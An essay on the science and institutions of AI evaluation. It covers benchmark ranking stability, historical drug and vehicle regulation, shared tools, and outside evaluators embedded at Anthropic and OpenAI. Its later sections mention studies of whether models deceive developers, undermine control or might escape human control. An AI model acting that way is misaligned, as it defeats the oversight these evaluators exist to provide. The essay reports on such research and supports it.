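Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He accepts the usual criticisms, but asks why benchmarks still drove so much progress in his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems).

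Hardt answers that rankings are far more stable than scores. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches the image-recognition test ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era systems on it from scratch, the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the evaluation science paper, cites a similar result. Another team wrote a new set of ImageNet test questions in 2019, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems hardly changed.

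Language models have weakened this stability. Developers train them on huge collections of text from the internet, so some models have had more practice than others at the kind of task in a test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are designed to test similar skills, much as mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings. The paper proposes giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, which makes the rankings more consistent. The results then describe a model's potential, which may differ from what a customer sees when using the model as sold. Outsiders also often cannot train a company's best models, as this method requires.

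When evaluators combine many tasks into one ranking, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and B wins the third. If models are ranked by the sum of their places, with the lowest total winning, A leads with 4 points to B's 5. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and has 6 points in total, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more a ranking depends on adding such irrelevant models.

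Hardt also worries that people are running out of ways to grade models that outperform them. Models can grade each other, but they favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a few human grades, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the human grading needed by at most half.

Some researchers build dynamic benchmarks by adding questions that defeat the latest models and then training models on those questions. Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of this, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Following the advice to keep refining tests therefore does not guarantee improvement, and evaluators need an outside check, such as monitoring, to tell whether a new version is better.

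Hardt mostly wants different things from a test than Weidinger's group does. In Koyejo's comparison, a benchmark is a compass when it helps developers choose between models, and a certificate when it shows outsiders that a product is safe enough to use. Developers choosing between models only need to know which is better, so Hardt's rankings may be enough for them. A regulator needs a score that is meaningful on its own, because the best of five medical chatbots may still be dangerous.

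### The missing theories

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation to have theories that researchers can state as testable hypotheses. Benchmark makers have rarely set out to test hypotheses. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, observe that people do not collect machine-learning datasets to test a specific scientific hypothesis.

The four-level framework does not fill this gap by itself. Evaluators can use a definition of demeaning text to decide what to count, but not to predict which systems will produce it, or when. Wallach and colleagues include "hypothesis validity" and "predictive validity" among the seven kinds of evidence they would use to judge a measurement, but evaluators who use these two need a hypothesis or a prediction from somewhere else.

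Hardt comes closer, with the testable claim that rankings carry over from one dataset to another. This held for image recognition but has held up less well for language models. It is also a theory about benchmarks, and doesn't cover how a chatbot will affect its users.

The history of thermometry suggests that evaluators need not wait for a full theory. Regnault found the best available thermometer by checking which instruments agreed, before physicists had settled what heat was. Small hypotheses could be enough to start with, such as the one in the code example that users will misapply working code more often when a model's legibility score is lower. Researchers could measure both for a dozen models, predict the rate of misapplied code for the next model before its release, and find out within weeks whether they were right.

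## Institutions, shared tools and money

Even a small study of misapplied code needs funding for researchers and access to usage records that only the developer holds. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend investing in institutions. They want capable testing bodies, tools that any evaluator can use, and standard documents in which developers report their results. They support this with the history of the US agencies responsible for food and drugs and for road safety. Their history of the food and drug agency is partly wrong, and correcting it changes the conclusion it supports.

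### How the United States came to require drug testing

Weidinger and colleagues write that campaigning by the chemist Harvey Wiley, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams and others led to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which led to the creation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They also write that Wiley's team at the FDA tested suspect chemicals on volunteers, the "Poison Squad". This chronology cannot be right, because Wiley died in 1930, eight years before the Act.

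Wiley was chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture and began the volunteer trials there in 1902, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. The trials showed that preservatives such as borax and formaldehyde were harmful. Adams wrote his articles against quack medicines in the same decade. Both men helped bring about an earlier law, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Enforcement passed to a separate agency in 1927, and that agency was called the Food and Drug Administration by 1930.

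The 1906 Act banned adulterated and mislabeled products, but it let companies sell new drugs without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that had saved many people with streptococcal infections. The solvent was diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Nobody at the company tested the product for toxicity before it released 240 gallons (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*). About six gallons killed 107 people, many of them children, and FDA staff tracked down most of the rest. Prosecutors charged the company with mislabeling, partly because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. The fine was $26,000. Officials had been working on a stronger law since 1933, and the deaths led Congress to pass it in 1938. The new law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it.

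The Poison Squad still supports part of the argument, because it shows that public money for testing can be useful even when the testers have no power over companies. Wiley could run trials for several years because a government department paid for them, and the evidence came before the law it helped to pass. But by 1937 the government had employed food and drug chemists for decades, and they could not stop an untested drug from going on sale because no law required the manufacturer to test it. The agency already existed before the 1938 Act, and the decisive change was the new legal power. Weidinger and colleagues present the Act as the agency's origin, which makes the creation of the institution look like the decisive step.

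Wiley had expected to need little legal force. He thought chemists would find violations and explain them to the companies, which would then correct them. According to Junod, lawyers and trade associations soon played a larger role than Wiley had foreseen, and the chemists could not develop methods fast enough for all the samples that inspectors brought in.

### What the figure of 613,501 lives means

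The second case is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which grew out of a 1966 law that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others had campaigned for. Weidinger and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. Their reference leads to an encyclopedia's biography of Adams, but the figure comes from Kahane (2015), *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

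Kahane started from actual deaths and worked out how many more people would have died in the same vehicles without their safety equipment. Earlier NHTSA studies had measured how much each device reduces the risk of death. For example, if 381 drivers wearing seat belts died in frontal crashes in 1999-model cars, about 510 would have died without air bags, which reduce the risk for such drivers by 25.3%. Without seat belts as well, the number rises to 879, and with the rigid steering columns of 1960 it reaches 1,000. The three devices would therefore have saved 619 drivers. Kahane's model repeats this calculation for each year's fatal crashes.

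The calculation compares real cars with the same cars stripped of their equipment, so it cannot show what would have happened without a regulator. It includes equipment that carmakers fitted before a standard required it, and improvements that no standard required. For example, carmakers generally improved their door locks in the 1960s, and the government later adopted the industry's standards for them. Seat belts account for more than half of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012, and they work only if people wear them. The largest increase in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, came when state laws prompted millions of people to use belts that were already in their cars.

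Weidinger and colleagues also quote Nader's 1985 claim that safety programs had already saved more than 150,000 lives, and they present the NHTSA estimate as a continuation of that trend. Kahane's annual figures total only about 61,000 through 1985. Nader may have counted lives saved by more than vehicle equipment, but then the two numbers measure different things and do not form a single trend.

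NHTSA's methods are a better argument for such an agency than its total. It has kept a record of every fatal crash in the United States since 1975, and by the time of Kahane's report it had published 82 studies of whether particular standards and devices worked on the road. No AI regulator has a similar record or set of studies.

### Shared tools and what they cost

AI evaluators have some shared tools. HELM, from Stanford, runs a large set of benchmarks on many language models under the same conditions. Weidinger and colleagues report that running it once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even with Anthropic and Microsoft waiving theirs, and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones. An older test such as GLUE ran on a laptop within a few hours.

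These sums are small by the standards of the fields the paper recommends imitating. If an hour on an A100 cost $2, the computing would have added $40,000, bringing the total to about $2,600 per model. HELM is also a collection of benchmarks, a kind of test that the paper argues is insufficient. Long studies of how patients or pupils use a chatbot would cost much more, mainly because of salaries.

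Staff time is already a large part of the cost of examining a leading developer. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. This took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

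Governments have also built tools. Weidinger and colleagues name Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's platform for running evaluations, and ARIA, a pilot program at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ARIA combines model tests with red teaming and trials by ordinary users, which brings it closer to the paper's first recommendation. In 2025 the authors considered both efforts early-stage. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was still working with Anthropic on the safety of Anthropic's models in December 2026.

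A newer US government framework for deciding which advanced models companies can release is much less open, as Marcus (2026) describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, went to court to learn its contents and received 132 pages of records, but Marcus writes that they revealed very little. If researchers cannot see how the government tests a model, they cannot find faults in the tests or reuse them.

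Documentation standards are cheaper than any of this. A model card is a standard document that a developer publishes with a model. Its template, which Margaret Mitchell, Raji and others proposed in 2019, has a section for results broken down by demographic group, which a developer cannot fill in without testing each group separately. An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. If a system is right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%.

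Weidinger and colleagues, who include Mitchell and Raji, write that the template made such breakdowns more common throughout machine learning, but they give no figures for the increase. They point out that platforms for sharing models have adopted several documentation templates and that some policies now require them. A developer who publishes a card voluntarily can still leave out the breakdown, although readers who know the template will notice.

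### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the most ambitious new arrangements, two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

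METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

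A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of the projects show how much the scope varies:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Under the agreement, it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
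- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act.

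Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having evaluators work inside AI companies because a model can do serious harm while its developer is using it internally, before outsiders test the finished version. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model is running. An outsider who receives only the finished model cannot examine its internal use or these procedures.

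### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure such access produces useful results. Access alone is not enough, because an evaluator may see everything a company knows and still find that the company knows very little. METR found a problem like this, which more access would not have fixed, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*.

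Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not state their safety claims in a standard form that outsiders could check. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, likewise said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

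Access has nevertheless produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR also read. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called a figure above 2 plausible in that version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

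Readers have to take much of that estimate on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to supply the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, explained in a letter to the committee's chair, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

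### Voluntary and compulsory testing

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation platforms that are "uncompromised, transparent and open". The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI do not meet that standard, because each company chooses its evaluators, agrees with them on what to examine and keeps some of the evidence from the public.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners get their authority from the law. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. METR also acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify many of them under the rules for accountants. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote. They limit Anthropic's control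 over what METR publishes, but give METR no legal right to stay.

The paper's own examples depend on companies being compelled to cooperate. A drug company must prove its product safe. By the early 1980s, manufacturers had recalled millions of faulty vehicles and tires because of NHTSA's monitoring. Weidinger and colleagues credit Nader's view that enforcement explains much of the agency's success. Their recommendations for AI, however, concentrate on investment and tools, and money alone would not oblige a reluctant developer to give evaluators access.

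California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but it is hard to decide what an audit should require. A chemist in 1937 could have tested the elixir for toxicity with existing methods, but no equally dependable test can show that an AI system will stay under human control. If legislators made today's tests compulsory, companies might learn to pass them without making their systems safer.

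That is a good reason to delay setting pass marks, but legislators could impose some duties without waiting for better tests. They could require developers to report serious incidents, record which model version each person used, and admit evaluators they cannot dismiss. Evaluators would then have better material for developing tests that a later law might require.

### Choosing what to test first

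No testing body could examine every use of a general-purpose chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues admit evaluation is not neutral, because choosing what to test gives some problems priority over others. They suggest starting with the highest-risk uses, such as in medicine, law, education and finance, or with uses that affect the most vulnerable people. They hope better evaluation in these areas will lead to safer systems for everyone.

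The two criteria can give priority to different products. A companionship chatbot for lonely teenagers belongs to none of the four fields, but its users may be easier to harm than a bank's customers. Somebody has to decide which comes first, and that decision can leave some products uncovered for a long time. Congress, for example, left cosmetics out of the 1906 Act and did not cover them until 1938.

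The evaluators now working inside AI companies mostly study whether models deceive their developers or resist control, and how fast the models are improving. These are reasonable subjects if a failure could be catastrophic, but a hospital could not use the results to judge whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. Developers also help choose the subjects, because the evaluators agree on the scope of the work with them. A publicly funded body could investigate uses that no company has asked anyone to examine.
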